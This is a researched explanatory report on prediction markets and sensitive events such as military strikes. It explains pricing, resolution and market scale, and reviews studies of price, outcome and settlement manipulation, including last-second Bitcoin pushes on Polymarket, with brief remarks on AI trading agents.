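# Risks from autonomous AI agents trading in prediction markets on sensitive events

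## How do prediction markets work, and which events are sensitive?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on whether a stated event happens. The event may be an election result, a football score, a central bank's next interest rate or a military strike. Betting on public affairs is centuries old (people wagered on the choice of a pope in 1503), and one of the first electronic prediction markets opened at the University of Iowa for the 1988 US presidential election. Two American companies now lead the business. Polymarket, founded in 2020, settles its trades on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Kalshi, which opened in 2021, is an exchange overseen by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator.

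Much of the worry about prediction markets is about events that someone already knows about or can cause. A newer worry is about AI systems that research and trade without a person approving each step. Both worries depend on how traders make and lose money on a contract.

### A contract on a military strike

An event contract usually pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. On February 21, 2026, for example, a contract on whether the United States would strike Iran by February 28 traded at $0.20, according to *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a study of every trade on Polymarket up to September 2026.

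A trader who bought 10,000 Yes shares at that price would have paid $2,000. The strike came on February 28, so the shares paid $10,000, a profit of $8,000 before fees. If the deadline had passed without a strike, the trader would have lost the $2,000. Someone else had to buy the matching 10,000 No shares for $8,000, at $0.80 each. That buyer lost the $8,000 when the strike came, but would otherwise have made a profit of $2,000. The two payments add up to the $10,000 that the winner collects.

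Neither trader has to wait for the outcome. If the price of Yes rose to $0.35 midweek, the first trader could sell for $3,500 and make a $1,500 profit, whether or not a strike followed.

People read the price as a probability because it is the chance at which a buyer expects to break even. If the chance of a strike is *p*, someone who buys 10,000 shares at $0.20 can expect to make 10,000 × (*p* − 0.20) dollars, which is zero when *p* is 20%. Someone who puts the chance at 30% expects to gain $1,000 by buying, and someone who puts it at 10% expects to gain $1,000 by taking the No side. Their trading moves the price until neither side wants to trade more, and that price is the implied probability.

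Fan and colleagues state two of the assumptions behind reading a price as a probability, that traders are neutral toward risk and that they value a dollar next month as much as a dollar today. A shipping firm that buys Yes shares as insurance against a war breaks the first assumption, since it may be willing to pay 25 cents for a 20% chance of receiving a dollar. Traders who bet more money also have more influence on the price, so one rich and mistaken trader can count for more than a hundred careful ones.

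On average the reading holds up quite well. Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, compared prices with payouts on Polymarket's first exchange, which ran from November 2022 to April 2026. Shares that changed hands at between 80 and 90 cents cost 85.2 cents on average and paid about 86.2. Shares below 10 cents cost 5.2 cents on average and paid just under 5, so long shots were slightly too dear. But sports and cryptocurrency make up most of the markets in that archive, and a good average over millions of trades cannot vouch for one price on one war. Nor does the strike itself show that $0.20 was wrong, since an event with a 20% chance happens one time in five. (Polymarket listed the same question under many deadlines, and the contract for December 31 stood at $0.75 on the same day.)

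### The order book and the market maker

Both venues form prices through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Suppose the cheapest Yes shares on offer are 3,000 at $0.20, 4,000 at $0.21 and 3,000 at $0.23. A trader who wants 10,000 at once buys all three lots for $2,130, and the latest price rises three cents to $0.23 without any news. If 50,000 shares had been on offer at $0.20, the same order would not have moved the price. Liquidity is how much people can trade before the price moves noticeably, and a market with little of it is called thin.

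Because a Yes share and a No share together always pay $1, Polymarket can also match an order to buy Yes at $0.20 with an order to buy No at $0.80. Its software then uses the combined $1, held in USDC, a digital token pegged to the US dollar, to create a new pair of shares. The company matches orders on its own computers and settles them on a blockchain called Polygon, which permanently records each trade's price, size and two account addresses.

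Much of the liquidity comes from market makers, traders or programs that continuously offer both to buy and to sell. One might bid $0.19 and ask $0.21, and earn two cents whenever it buys a share from one customer and sells it to another. This is profitable as long as most customers know no more than the market maker. Someone who has learned that the order for a strike has gone out will buy everything on offer at $0.21, and the market maker loses 79 cents on each share when the strike happens. Economists call this adverse selection. Market makers usually defend themselves by quoting a wider gap or withdrawing, and either response reduces liquidity for everyone else.

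A small share of traders supplies most of the standing offers on Polymarket. Qin and Yang found that the top 1% of addresses making these offers accounted for 84.1% of the volume on that side of trades. They count any address whose standing offer another trader accepts, so the group of roughly 12,000 addresses includes more than professional market makers, and a single firm may own many of them.

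### Resolution

Somebody must decide whether the event happened. This decision, the resolution, fixes who gets the money.

Kalshi settles contracts much as an ordinary futures exchange does. It files rules for each contract with the CFTC, naming the accepted sources and the condition for a Yes. Its staff then apply those rules and pay the winners. The rules can matter more than the contract's title. In February 2026, Kalshi listed a contract on whether Ali Khamenei would lose the post of Iran's supreme leader before March 1. American and Israeli strikes killed him on February 28, but holders of Yes did not receive $1, because the rules required the contract to settle at the last price before his death.

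Polymarket also writes a rule for each market, but an oracle decides the outcome. An oracle is a data source or voting system that reports outcomes to a blockchain market. Polymarket's oracle, UMA, is called "optimistic" because it accepts a proposed answer unless someone objects.

1. Once the outcome is known or the deadline passes, a participant proposes Yes or No.
2. During a challenge window, anyone may dispute the proposal.
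3. If a dispute goes to a vote, holders of the UMA token who have locked up tokens as a stake vote in secret for 24 hours and reveal their votes over the next 24.
4. An answer wins with at least 65% of the staked tokens behind it; failing that, the vote moves to another round.

Voters who abstain or vote with the minority lose part of their stake, so every voter has a reason to vote the way they expect others to, which will normally be for the truth. According to UMA, 99.8% of requests never reach a vote.

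### Users and scale

The two companies know different things about their customers. Kalshi checks people's identities when they open accounts, which allowed it to fine and suspend three congressional candidates in April 2026 for betting on their own campaigns. However, identity checks do not show what a customer has learned at work, and outsiders cannot see which trades came from the same Kalshi account.

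On Polymarket's international platform, by contrast, anyone can see every trade an account, or wallet, has made, but not the owner's name. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) used only public records to select nearly 12,000 accounts that had traded on ten large events and track their activity for six weeks. A wallet may belong to one person, several people or a program, and one person may own many wallets.

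Traders' locations are uncertain too. Polymarket's international platform is outside CFTC regulation and blocks Americans, but they can get around the block with software that disguises their location. The statistician Harry Crane estimated that US traders made up about 30% of its volume in the year to April 2026, according to The Block's *Kalshi and Polymarket's combined volume reaches all-time high in July*. A separate platform, Polymarket US, operates under the CFTC and opened to all American users in May. Its monthly trading grew from $5 billion in July to about $14.8 billion in October. The October figure is from the data service TickerTracker, cited in EconoTimes' *Polymarket Reports a $1.8 Billion Revenue Pace as U.S. Trading Climbs* (2026).

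Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) summarizes a count by the investment firm a16z crypto, which put notional trading volume at a record $123.6 billion in October 2026. Notional volume counts every contract at the $1 it might pay, so the 10,000 Iran shares add $10,000 to the total although the buyer spent $2,000. Traders actually paid $22.7 billion that month. Open interest, the contracts still awaiting an outcome, stood at $3.1 billion.

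Parlays widen the gap between reported volume and the money traders stake. A parlay pays only if several things all happen, so it can cost a fraction of a cent for each dollar of possible payout. *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* (Tupikova, 2026) reports a day in September when long-shot parlays made up 38% of Kalshi's $3 billion volume on stakes of just $4.1 million. Over the whole third quarter, parlays made up about $68 billion of Kalshi's $142 billion volume, according to *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026). Blockchain records can also overstate volume because order routing creates duplicate entries. When Qin and Yang removed these, Polymarket's recorded volume fell from $60.9 billion to $28.6 billion.

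Sports and cryptocurrency account for much of the trading. From July 2024 to April 2026, sports made up 80% of volume on Kalshi and 39% on Polymarket's international platform, cryptocurrency made up 7% and 20%, and politics (including geopolitics) made up 4% and 32%, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months*. Sports then drove most of the rise in the two companies' combined volume from $26 billion in May 2026 to $53 billion in July (Radde 2026, *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July*). The US midterm elections drew a total of $2.7 billion in trading, compared with $8.5 billion for the 2024 elections (Radde 2026, *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*).

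Markets on war are an even smaller niche. Of the 2.37 million Polymarket markets that Fan and colleagues collected, 3,686 concerned geopolitical conflicts, or about one in 640. In the conflict markets they examined, they flagged 13.8% of traded shares as wash trades, in which linked accounts trade with one another and end up with the same positions they started with. Yet these prices also reach people who never trade. Dow Jones announced in January 2026 that it would show Polymarket odds in its publications, including *The Wall Street Journal*, and an article in a US Army intelligence bulletin proposed using such odds as early indicators of security threats.

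### Sensitive events

An event is sensitive, in the sense that matters here, if it has at least one of three features.

Violent events are the most obviously sensitive. Polymarket users bet in November 2025 on whether Russian forces would take the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad by the 15th. A Yes share paid out on a military conquest, which made the market sensitive even though the battle was in plain view and no small group could simply decide its result.

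When an event is planned in secret, some people know the answer to a market's question while others are still guessing. The US raid on Venezuela in January 2026, which removed President Nicolás Maduro, was a state secret until it began, so everyone who planned it knew more than traders relying on public information.

The last feature is that a few people control the outcome. Traders could bet on whether George Santos, a former congressman, would attend the 2026 State of the Union address. Santos could know the answer without any classified information because the decision was his.

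The features often occur together, and the strike on Iran had all three. A central bank's rate decision involves secrecy and control but not violence. A large election fits the category poorly, since millions of people decide it and none of them knows the total beforehand. Many contracts related to an election fit well, though, such as whether a candidate will withdraw or whom a nominee will pick as running mate. Tomorrow's rainfall normally has none of the features. The category's boundary is loose, and a contract on what a single athlete will do in a single game would fall inside it.

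### Bots, AI agents and the ways to profit

Programs have traded on these venues for years. Most are simple bots, which trade by fixed rules. For example, a bot might buy a Yes share and a No share whenever the two together cost less than $1. If they cost $0.58 and $0.40, the bot spends $0.98 on a pair that is certain to pay $1. This rule works the same way whatever the contract is about.

An AI agent is built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. It can research, decide and trade over many steps without anyone approving each one. Given a budget and the Iran contract, it might search the news for troop movements, estimate the chance of a strike, compare this with the price, place an order and revise its estimate the next morning. Fan and colleagues used an agent for research but not for trading. It searched the web twice for the first report of each geopolitical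 event in their study, and a third search resolved any disagreement between the two answers. An agent may also write a bot and leave it running, so the distinction between the two kinds of program is not always clear.

The blockchain records that a wallet traded, but researchers have to infer from when and how it trades whether a person, a bot or an agent was behind it. Reports on professional traders can be just as unclear. Chernikova (2026), in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*, writes that hedge funds are testing models on Kalshi, which could mean bots or agents.

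Whoever or whatever places the order, the honest way to make money is to forecast better than the current price. There are three others.

Price manipulation is trading to shift a price without information that justifies the shift. Someone who holds 10,000 Yes shares bought at $0.20 might push the price to $0.30 with further orders, then sell to people who think the rise reflects new information. A manipulator may also have a motive outside the market, such as a candidate's supporter who wants newspapers to print better odds.

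Some traders have better information than others, and may even know the outcome in advance. Trading on such information is called informed trading, and much of it is lawful. For example, an analyst might trade on what she learns from satellite pictures of air bases. Informed trading becomes insider trading when the information is not public and the trader breaches a duty to keep it secret or not to use it. An officer who bought the Iran contract after reading the orders would be insider trading.

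A trader can also change the result. Outcome manipulation means causing or preventing the event so that the contract pays. Settlement manipulation means distorting the data, report or reference price that decides the payout, without changing the event itself. Someone who controls an event can combine several of these methods. For example, Santos could have raised the price by saying he would attend, then bet against his attendance and stayed at home.

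## Can a trader push a price away from the truth, and does it stay there?

Anyone who buys enough shares at once raises the price, whether or not they know anything about the event. Economists disagree about how long the change lasts. The older view is that other traders notice the mistake, bet against it and bring the price back within hours or days. But in a large field experiment, *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) moved prices at random and found that the effects were still present two months later. In all of this research, human traders or the researchers themselves moved the prices, so anything it implies about AI agents is an inference.

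### Why a manipulator can make prices more accurate

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) makes the best-known argument that prediction markets can resist manipulation. The manipulator in its model wants trading profits but also wants the price to be close to a private target, with a penalty proportional to the square of the distance between the two. The other traders know that a manipulator may be present, but they do not know the target.

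Suppose other traders expect the manipulator to buy about 10,000 Yes shares. If buy orders arrive for 10,000 extra shares, they attribute them to the manipulator and the price doesn't change. If orders arrive for 15,000, the additional 5,000 might come from a manipulator buying more than expected or from someone with news, so the price rises a little. If orders arrive for only 6,000, the price falls. These errors cancel out on average, so the manipulator's average target has no effect on the price in the model.

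Manipulation can make prices more accurate because the money a manipulator stands to lose gives other traders a reason to do research. Suppose a contract trades at $0.20 and an analyst suspects that this is too low. Satellite pictures costing $600 would show her that the true chance is 30%. In a thin market, she might be able to buy only 4,000 shares, at an average of $0.25, before the price reached $0.30. Her expected profit of $200 would not cover the cost of the pictures. Now suppose a manipulator who wants a low price offers 10,000 shares at $0.20. The analyst can expect to make $1,000 on those shares alone, so she pays for the pictures, buys all the manipulator's shares and keeps buying until the price is $0.30. The harder the manipulator's target price is to guess, the more money informed traders can win, and Hanson and Oprea show that this can make prices more accurate on average.

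In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson separates two claims that critics tend to confuse. A particular manipulator's buy order does raise the price. Manipulators improve price accuracy only on average, across everything they might want and everything traders might know. A reader asked how an insider with true information could ever move the price if other traders discount large orders so well. Hanson answered that a single order can move it, whether it comes from an insider or a manipulator. The average improvement is therefore little help to an editor or an intelligence analyst who looks at one price on one afternoon.

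The argument also holds only if other traders have enough money to bet against the manipulator and some way of learning the truth. In *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*, an earlier version of the work, Hanson and Oprea (2004) assume that traders are risk-neutral, so any edge is worth betting on. In *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Huang and Shoham study a manipulator who does not care about losing money. This manipulator does best by imitating a trader with very favorable private information, and by varying how favorable it seems so that others cannot simply correct for the manipulation.

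The theory fits secret events least well. Traders could not easily have learned the date of the raid on Venezuela through honest research, so someone who had pushed down the price of a contract on the raid beforehand would mostly have lost money to people who knew about it and had a duty not to trade.

### Prices that recovered

Hanson, Oprea and the economist David Porter tested the idea in the laboratory in 2006. They gave traders partial information about what an asset was worth, and paid some of them extra if its price was high. These manipulators bid more, but the other traders adjusted the prices at which they would deal, and prices were no less accurate. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues asked outsiders to forecast an asset's value from its price alone, and the prices improved their forecasts. In a second set of markets, some traders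 had a stake in the outsiders' forecasts and tried to mislead them. Hanson counts the laboratory work as confirmation that manipulators cannot hurt accuracy.

*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) reports the opposite result from an experiment designed to favor manipulators. When manipulators had plenty of money and no goal besides manipulation, prices stopped reflecting what traders knew and misled the people who relied on them. Laboratory experiments can therefore produce either result, depending largely on how much money the experimenter gives each side.

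Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, studied real bettors at horse tracks, where the odds depend on how much money people have staked on each horse. Camerer found pairs of horses with similar odds, placed a large bet on one of them and later cancelled it. The first round, described in Camerer (1996), in *Can Asset Markets be Manipulated?*, used bets of $500 each at a large track, and the second used $1,000 bets at a smaller track. In both rounds the odds moved visibly, but the net effect on other people's betting was close to zero. Some bettors seem to have read the bet as a sign of inside knowledge while others did not, and their reactions roughly offset each other. But Camerer withdrew each bet after about 12 minutes, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a manipulator leaves the money in.

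Elections provide a longer record. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, collected 3,701 betting prices from newspapers on presidential, state and city races between 1880 and 1944, when party officials bet openly in New York's large election betting market. They found 19 published accusations that someone was deliberately moving the odds. Around the alleged pushes in favor of Democratic presidential candidates, the Democrat's price jumped by about 12 cents over two days and then fell back toward its earlier range. When they added state and city races, the price was still above that range five days later, which suggests that distortions lasted longer in smaller races. The accusations are weak evidence, because Rhode and Strumpf could not establish that anyone had manipulated the odds or rule out that real news had moved them.

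The data are far better for the 2004 presidential market at TradeSports, a Dublin-based exchange that gave researchers a record of every trade over six weeks. On October 15, the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election fell from 54 to 10 within minutes, and TradeSports confirmed that a single investor's trades caused the drop. Three minutes after the selling stopped, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. The effect of a 13-point fall on September 13 lasted about 45 minutes.

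One of the two economists had also tried to move prices on the Iowa market himself in 2000, making 11 planned trades over the summer and fall. He used a digit in the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose whether to back the Democrat or the Republican, so the trades were not based on news. He staked $3,116 in all, about 2% of the market's total volume, and traded late in the evening, when few people were watching and a push had its best chance of lasting. On average, the contracts he backed returned 4% within half an hour. Half of that gain was gone after two hours and all of it within twelve. Iowa listed two contracts on the same race, one on who would win the popular vote and one on the candidates' vote shares. When he pushed only one of them, the other did not move much, which suggests that traders had not mistaken the push for news.

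### An experiment on 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger test on Manifold, a site where users write their own questions and trade in a currency called Mana. At the time, users could buy 100 Mana for $1 and donate winnings to charity at the same rate, but they could not cash Mana out. Between December 2023 and April 2024, the two economists randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. In one group they bought Yes shares until the price rose by 5 points, in another they bought No shares until it fell by 5 points, and they left the third alone. After these trades, they recorded the price in every market hourly for 30 days.

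The pushes opened a gap of 10 points between the average prices of the first two groups. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week and 6.9 after 30 days. Rasooly and Rozzi had planned to stop there, but because the effect persisted, they took another reading at 60 days, when the gap was 5.6 points. The gap combines the effects of upward and downward pushes, so about half of it, or 2.8 points of a typical 5-point push, remained after two months. The 95% confidence interval for the 60-day gap is wide, at roughly 3 to 8 points, but it excludes zero. Because assignment was random, news about the events should have affected both groups alike and is unlikely to explain the gap.

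Other traders undid more of the push in some markets than in others. The table shows the share undone after one week. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the feature had no effect.

| Feature of the market | Undone, with the feature | Undone, without it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.04 |
| Same question also on Metaculus, a forecasting site | 47% | 23% | 0.10 |
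| Number of traders at or above the median | 33% | 17% | 0.06 |
| Total volume at or above the median | 31% | 19% | 0.19 |

All of these differences are in the expected direction, but only the first is statistically significant at the 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi also didn't assign the features at random, so prices in busy markets may have recovered more for some other reason. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, 56 on average, people had undone only 37% of the push after a week.

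Traders may have less reason to correct a price when only play money is at stake. Rasooly and Rozzi could test this when Manifold introduced a second currency, Sweepcash, which users could redeem at about a dollar per unit. From December 2024 they pushed 110 Sweepcash markets up or down by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. The 8-point gap between the two groups shrank to 5.9 points after one day and 4.6 after six. Correction may have been somewhat faster than with Mana, the play money, but the sample was too small to be sure. Manifold closed the Sweepcash markets in February 2025, so the follow-up lasted a week at most.

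The main limitation of both experiments is that the markets were small. Markets in the main experiment had 27 traders on average, and Rasooly and Rozzi left out any that would have cost more than 200 Mana, or $2, to move by 5 points. The sample included 30 questions on Israel and the Palestinian territories and 21 on the war in Ukraine, but none was close in size to a contract with millions of dollars bet on it. However, the pushes lasted even though bots that look for mispriced shares did a large part of the trading on Manifold. It is unclear from these experiments whether AI agents would correct prices faster.

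### What a five-point push costs

The way Manifold sets prices helps explain why people left the pushes in place. Its users trade with an automated market maker, a program that holds a reserve of Yes and No shares and sets prices by formula. In the simplest version, the constant product rule, the number of Yes shares in the reserve times the number of No shares stays the same after every trade. The price of Yes is the number of No shares divided by the total number of shares in the reserve.

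1. The program starts with 100 Yes and 100 No shares. The product is 10,000 and the price is 0.50.
2. A trader pays 10.55 units of currency to buy Yes. The program turns the money into 10.55 new pairs of shares, so it now holds 110.55 of each kind.
3. It gives the trader Yes shares until the product is back to 10,000. That leaves 90.45 Yes shares in the reserve, so the trader receives about 20.1.
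4. The new price is 110.55 ÷ (110.55 + 90.45), or 0.55.

The trader has paid an average of 0.525 units per share for 20.1 shares. If the true chance is one half, those shares are worth about 10.05 units, so the push has an expected cost of about 0.50 units.

A trader who knows the true chance is one half can restore the price by buying 20.1 No shares for 9.55 units. This trader expects to gain 0.50 units, the same amount the manipulator expects to lose. That is a return of about 5%, but the money is locked up until resolution unless the trader sells early, and there is an even chance of losing all of it. On a Manifold market where it took 200 Mana to move the price from 50% to 55%, the expected reward for correcting it was worth about ten cents.

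Moving the price from 0.50 to 0.70 takes 52.75 units and has an expected cost of 9.11, which is 18 times the loss from a 5-point push for four times the distance. Whoever corrects the price can collect all of that loss. Under this rule, small distortions are therefore cheap to create and hardly worth removing. With reserves a thousand times larger, the 5-point push would take about 10,550 units, and correcting it would earn about 500. In the order books of Polymarket and Kalshi, no formula sets the cost, which depends heavily on how quickly other traders replace the offers that a push uses up.

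Rasooly and Rozzi also simulated how traders who dislike risk respond to a push. They gave 11 traders opinions spread evenly from 0% to 100% and moved the price from 0.50 to 0.55. The traders undid only about 40% of the move, because their money was limited and all but the two who felt certain held some of it back. With 61 traders, they undid 82%. In another version, the traders gave up their own opinions and took the latest price as the best available estimate, and they undid none of the move.

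### Why the studies disagree

The traders in Hanson and Oprea's model would bet on any advantage, however small, while most of those in Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations hold back. Real traders probably hold back too. The useful question is therefore why traders find it attractive to correct prices in some markets and not in others.

Outside evidence is probably the most important factor in how quickly a price recovers. Traders in the presidential markets of 2000 and 2004 could compare a strange price with the latest polls. A Manifold user who saw an obscure question move from 40% to 45% often had nothing to compare it with, and might reasonably have assumed that another trader had new information. Questions that also appeared on Metaculus recovered faster, which fits this explanation.

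The size of the push also matters. The 2004 attack took an incumbent president's price from 54 to 10 in a few minutes. No plausible news would do that and leave no trace anywhere else, so the drop looked like a chance to buy. A 5-point change looks like an ordinary day's trading. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that medium-sized pushes persist most, because tiny ones have little effect and huge ones are not believable, but they did not vary the size enough to test this.

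Sample size may also explain part of the disagreement. Eleven trades in one election are enough to show that most of a push disappears, but not whether one or two points remain a month later, because by then campaign news has moved the price by much more than that. Detecting such a small effect required averaging out the news across hundreds of markets.

Nobody has tested whether large markets are safe from lasting manipulation. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that a push might even last longer where a great deal of money is at stake, because it costs more to undo and because an expensive order looks more like it came from someone with information. The findings also suggest that a push could last in a little-traded contract on a secret operation, which has few participants, no polls and no public evidence against which to check a rise from 10% to 15%. Pushes lasted under those conditions on other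 kinds of question, but no experiment has tested markets on sensitive events separately.

### Reading intent from trades

Knowing that someone moved a price does not reveal why. Rhode and Strumpf had a record of every trade in the 2004 attacks but could not determine the seller's motive. A commentator at *National Review Online* accused the seller of trying to help John Kerry, Bush's opponent. The October trades fit that accusation fairly well, since a seller who only wanted money would have sold slowly at prices near 54 instead of accepting as little as 10. Buying the shares back immediately would have cost the trader more than a tenth of the investment. But a panicking seller or a mistyped order could have produced the same trades. The September trades could have made a 4% profit by Rhode and Strumpf's most generous estimate, so the seller might have made those for money.

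Two later elections raised the same problem on a larger scale. In 2012 a trader on the exchange Intrade bet heavily on Mitt Romney, an apparent attempt at manipulation that the economists David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi examined. In 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a mysterious $30 million wave of bets on Donald Trump had moved the price on Polymarket. Romney lost and Trump won, but the results don't reveal the bettors' motives, since sincere believers often lose and a manipulator may happen to back the winner. The buyer might also be a company insuring itself against one candidate's victory, with no wish to change the odds. Or the buyer may hold another contract whose payout depends on the price, in which case the push is settlement manipulation.

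Polymarket's public records may show whether a wallet's owner buys gradually or all at once, but not whether the owner works for a campaign.

### What a push buys outside the market

A manipulator who wants publicity does not need the price to stay wrong for long. In October 2004, a trader invested about $20,000 in an attack that faded within minutes, but *The Wall Street Journal* covered it. Rhode and Strumpf point out that the attack succeeded if the trader wanted attention. A full-page advertisement in the newspaper would have cost $200,000.

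Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, looked for this link across the whole site. They matched 173.7 million Polymarket trades from 2024 and 2025 with 6,990 English-language news articles that mentioned prediction markets. A language model picked out sentences that quoted odds and tied 918 of them to a particular market. Two people independently checked 303 of its choices and agreed with nearly all of them.

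The researchers then searched for sudden, one-sided moves, in which the price changed by at least 5 points while net buying or selling was in the top tenth of that market's record for the previous 30 days. They found 44,976. To see whether journalists followed these moves, they compared weeks with and without a sharp move in the same market. They measured the share of potentially relevant articles that quoted the market's odds, so that a busy news week would not look like a rise in interest in the odds. That share was about 33% higher after a sharp move. The pattern held in both years for sports, politics, finance and cryptocurrency, but not for technology, culture or weather.

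Coverage depended most on how prominent the market already was. On a common scale, the market's earlier trading volume predicted citation almost four times as strongly as the size of the price move did.

Ibrahim and Zaki also estimated the cost of a price move that journalists cite. For each contract, they measured how far the price usually moved per dollar of net buying, then calculated the dollars associated with a 5-point change. They divided the typical cost by the share of sharp moves that a news article cited within a week. In the least prominent fifth of cases, a 5-point move took $5,171 and journalists cited 0.55% of the moves. In the most prominent fifth, it took $56,927 and journalists cited 6.9%. Because the more expensive moves were also cited more often, the cost per cited move was between $0.7 million and $1.0 million at every level of prominence. It varied far more by topic,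 from $293,000 for culture and $455,000 for politics to $5.58 million for sports.

These figures count all the money spent on trades, but the trader receives shares that can be resold or may even pay out. In the constant product example, the expected loss was less than 5% of the money spent. If the same ratio held on Polymarket, $800,000 of trading would carry an expected loss of about $38,000, although an order book might not behave that way. The estimate could also be too low, because it relies on how often journalists cited sharp moves of every kind. Many of those moves presumably followed real events, and a push with no event behind it might attract less coverage. Ibrahim and Zaki could also measure the effect of trading on price for only 43% of the contracts they examined.

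These findings don't show that anyone manipulated a market, or that price moves caused the coverage. Suppose word gets out that bombers have left their base. Traders buy the strike contract, its price jumps 10 points, and the next day's articles quote the odds. The records would show a sharp one-sided move followed by a citation, although news of the bombers caused both. Ibrahim and Zaki tried to account for this by comparing markets that moved sharply with markets on the same topic in the same week that did not. Journalists still cited the first group more often. But that comparison cannot rule out the effect of news that concerns only one contract, as news about a military strike usually does. The increase was still about 27% when the researchers counted only citations from later days, but reporters often write about an event the day after traders react to it, so the timing doesn't show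 that price moves caused the coverage either.

A better test would change the odds that journalists see while the news stays the same. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest studying what happened when particular newsrooms began to receive live odds, on dates unrelated to any one event. Kalshi's agreements with CNN and CNBC date from December 2025, and its agreement with Fox and Polymarket's with Dow Jones date from early 2026, so most of that evidence postdates Ibrahim and Zaki's data.

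## Can traders change the outcome or the ruling instead?

A trader who pushes a price up usually has to sell before other people correct it. That deadline doesn't apply to a trader who can change what the contract pays, because a winning share is worth $1 at settlement whatever its price was an hour earlier. The trader could interfere with the event, the source that reports it, or the procedure that turns the report into a payment. In a market on a missile strike, for example, somebody might delay the launch, press a reporter to describe the damage differently, or find a way out of paying after losing the bet.

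The best evidence comes from bets on the price of Bitcoin, where researchers can compare thousands of nearly identical contracts. The evidence from war markets is limited to a few incidents, with no sign that AI agents took part.

### Changing the event

If a trader holds 10,000 Yes shares that each pay $1 if a military strike happens, raising the chance of the strike from 20% to 60% adds 10,000 × $0.40, or $4,000, to the expected payout. The gain is the number of shares times the change in probability, so the reward for interfering is larger in a liquid market, where people can buy many shares cheaply. Interfering is worthwhile only if the reward outweighs the expense and risk of punishment combined.

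Most violent events would be extremely hard to bring about, and few people could do it at all. Timing is much easier to change. The contracts on a US strike on Iran had many different deadlines, so an official who moved the operation from one side of midnight to the other would have changed which of them paid. This is an inference from how the contracts work, and nobody has shown that an official did it. Ordinary people can also cause some harmful events. When Polymarket offered contracts on the Southern California wildfires of January 2025, several US senators objected that they gave people a reason to commit arson. The most serious concern is that a market will pay someone for a killing.

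### A five-minute bet on Bitcoin

Anyone with enough money can move Bitcoin's price, at least briefly. Since February 12, 2026, Polymarket has opened trading on a new contract every five minutes on whether Bitcoin will finish a five-minute period at or above its starting price. Until August, the result depended on one price reading at the start and one at the end, both from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. Someone who held Up shares could buy Bitcoin just before the closing reading to push the price up. The purchase might lose money, but if it raised the price to the starting level or higher, every Up share paid $1.

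Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found strong signs that traders were doing this. They studied Bitcoin trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, whose price stays close to Chainlink's. In a typical five-minute period, people traded about 105,000 shares on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. Even with that much trading on Binance, a small move in the last few seconds could decide a close contract, because Bitcoin typically moved by less than 0.07% over the five minutes.

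The researchers divided each period into ten-second intervals and compared the 56 days after the launch with 100 days in 2025, before any of these contracts existed. They measured net order flow, the difference between the amounts of Bitcoin that traders bought and sold by accepting standing offers. Relative to the rest of the period, net order flow in the last ten seconds was about 50% higher after the launch than in 2025. About a tenth of the price move in those seconds reversed within the next ten, which had not happened before the launch. If real news had caused the move, the price would have stayed at its new level.

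The effect was largest when pushing the price was most likely to change the outcome. In about 6% of periods, Up shares still cost between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close. The jump in order flow was 3.9 times as large in these periods as in the others, and about a quarter of the price move reversed.

To see whether late bursts of Bitcoin trading changed results, Dai and colleagues picked out the tenth of periods with the most lopsided trading at the end, 1,613 out of 16,073. In each, net order flow in the last ten seconds was at least 16 times its typical level earlier in the period. They labeled these periods "manipulated" without looking at the contract's price or result. When one side was trading at 90 cents or more and the burst ran against it, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods.

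Some of these bursts presumably came from traders reacting to real news, whose trades would also have moved Bitcoin against the favorite, so the 34% is not the success rate of deliberate attempts.

### Who made the money

Dai and colleagues classed a wallet as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five of the manipulated periods and made at least $2,000 in total across them. Of roughly 243,000 wallets, 821 met both conditions. Together they made $8.2 million in those periods, or about $10,000 each over two months, and roughly broke even in the other periods. Market makers lost $0.6 million in the manipulated periods, and everyone else lost $7.6 million.

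This method identifies manipulators by their profits, without observing their intent. Binance's trade records show prices and sizes but not names, so the researchers could not match a wallet to the Bitcoin purchase that helped it. Some of the 821 may have held, by luck, the side that someone else was pushing. Breaking even at other times does not rule out luck, since a group chosen for its winnings in some periods would probably have ordinary results in others. The $8.2 million also leaves out Polymarket's fees and whatever the pushes cost on Binance.

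The timing of the bursts is evidence against an innocent explanation, hedging. A market maker that has sold many Up shares loses money if Bitcoin rises, and can protect itself by buying Bitcoin. If it bought late, it might unintentionally push the price high enough for Up to win. But market makers' exposure built up steadily through the five minutes, while net Bitcoin buying on Binance was close to zero after 215 seconds and then about $1.7 million arrived in the last ten seconds. Dai and colleagues add that pushes often overturned bets that were almost settled, when a share's value hardly responds to Bitcoin's price and there is little to hedge.

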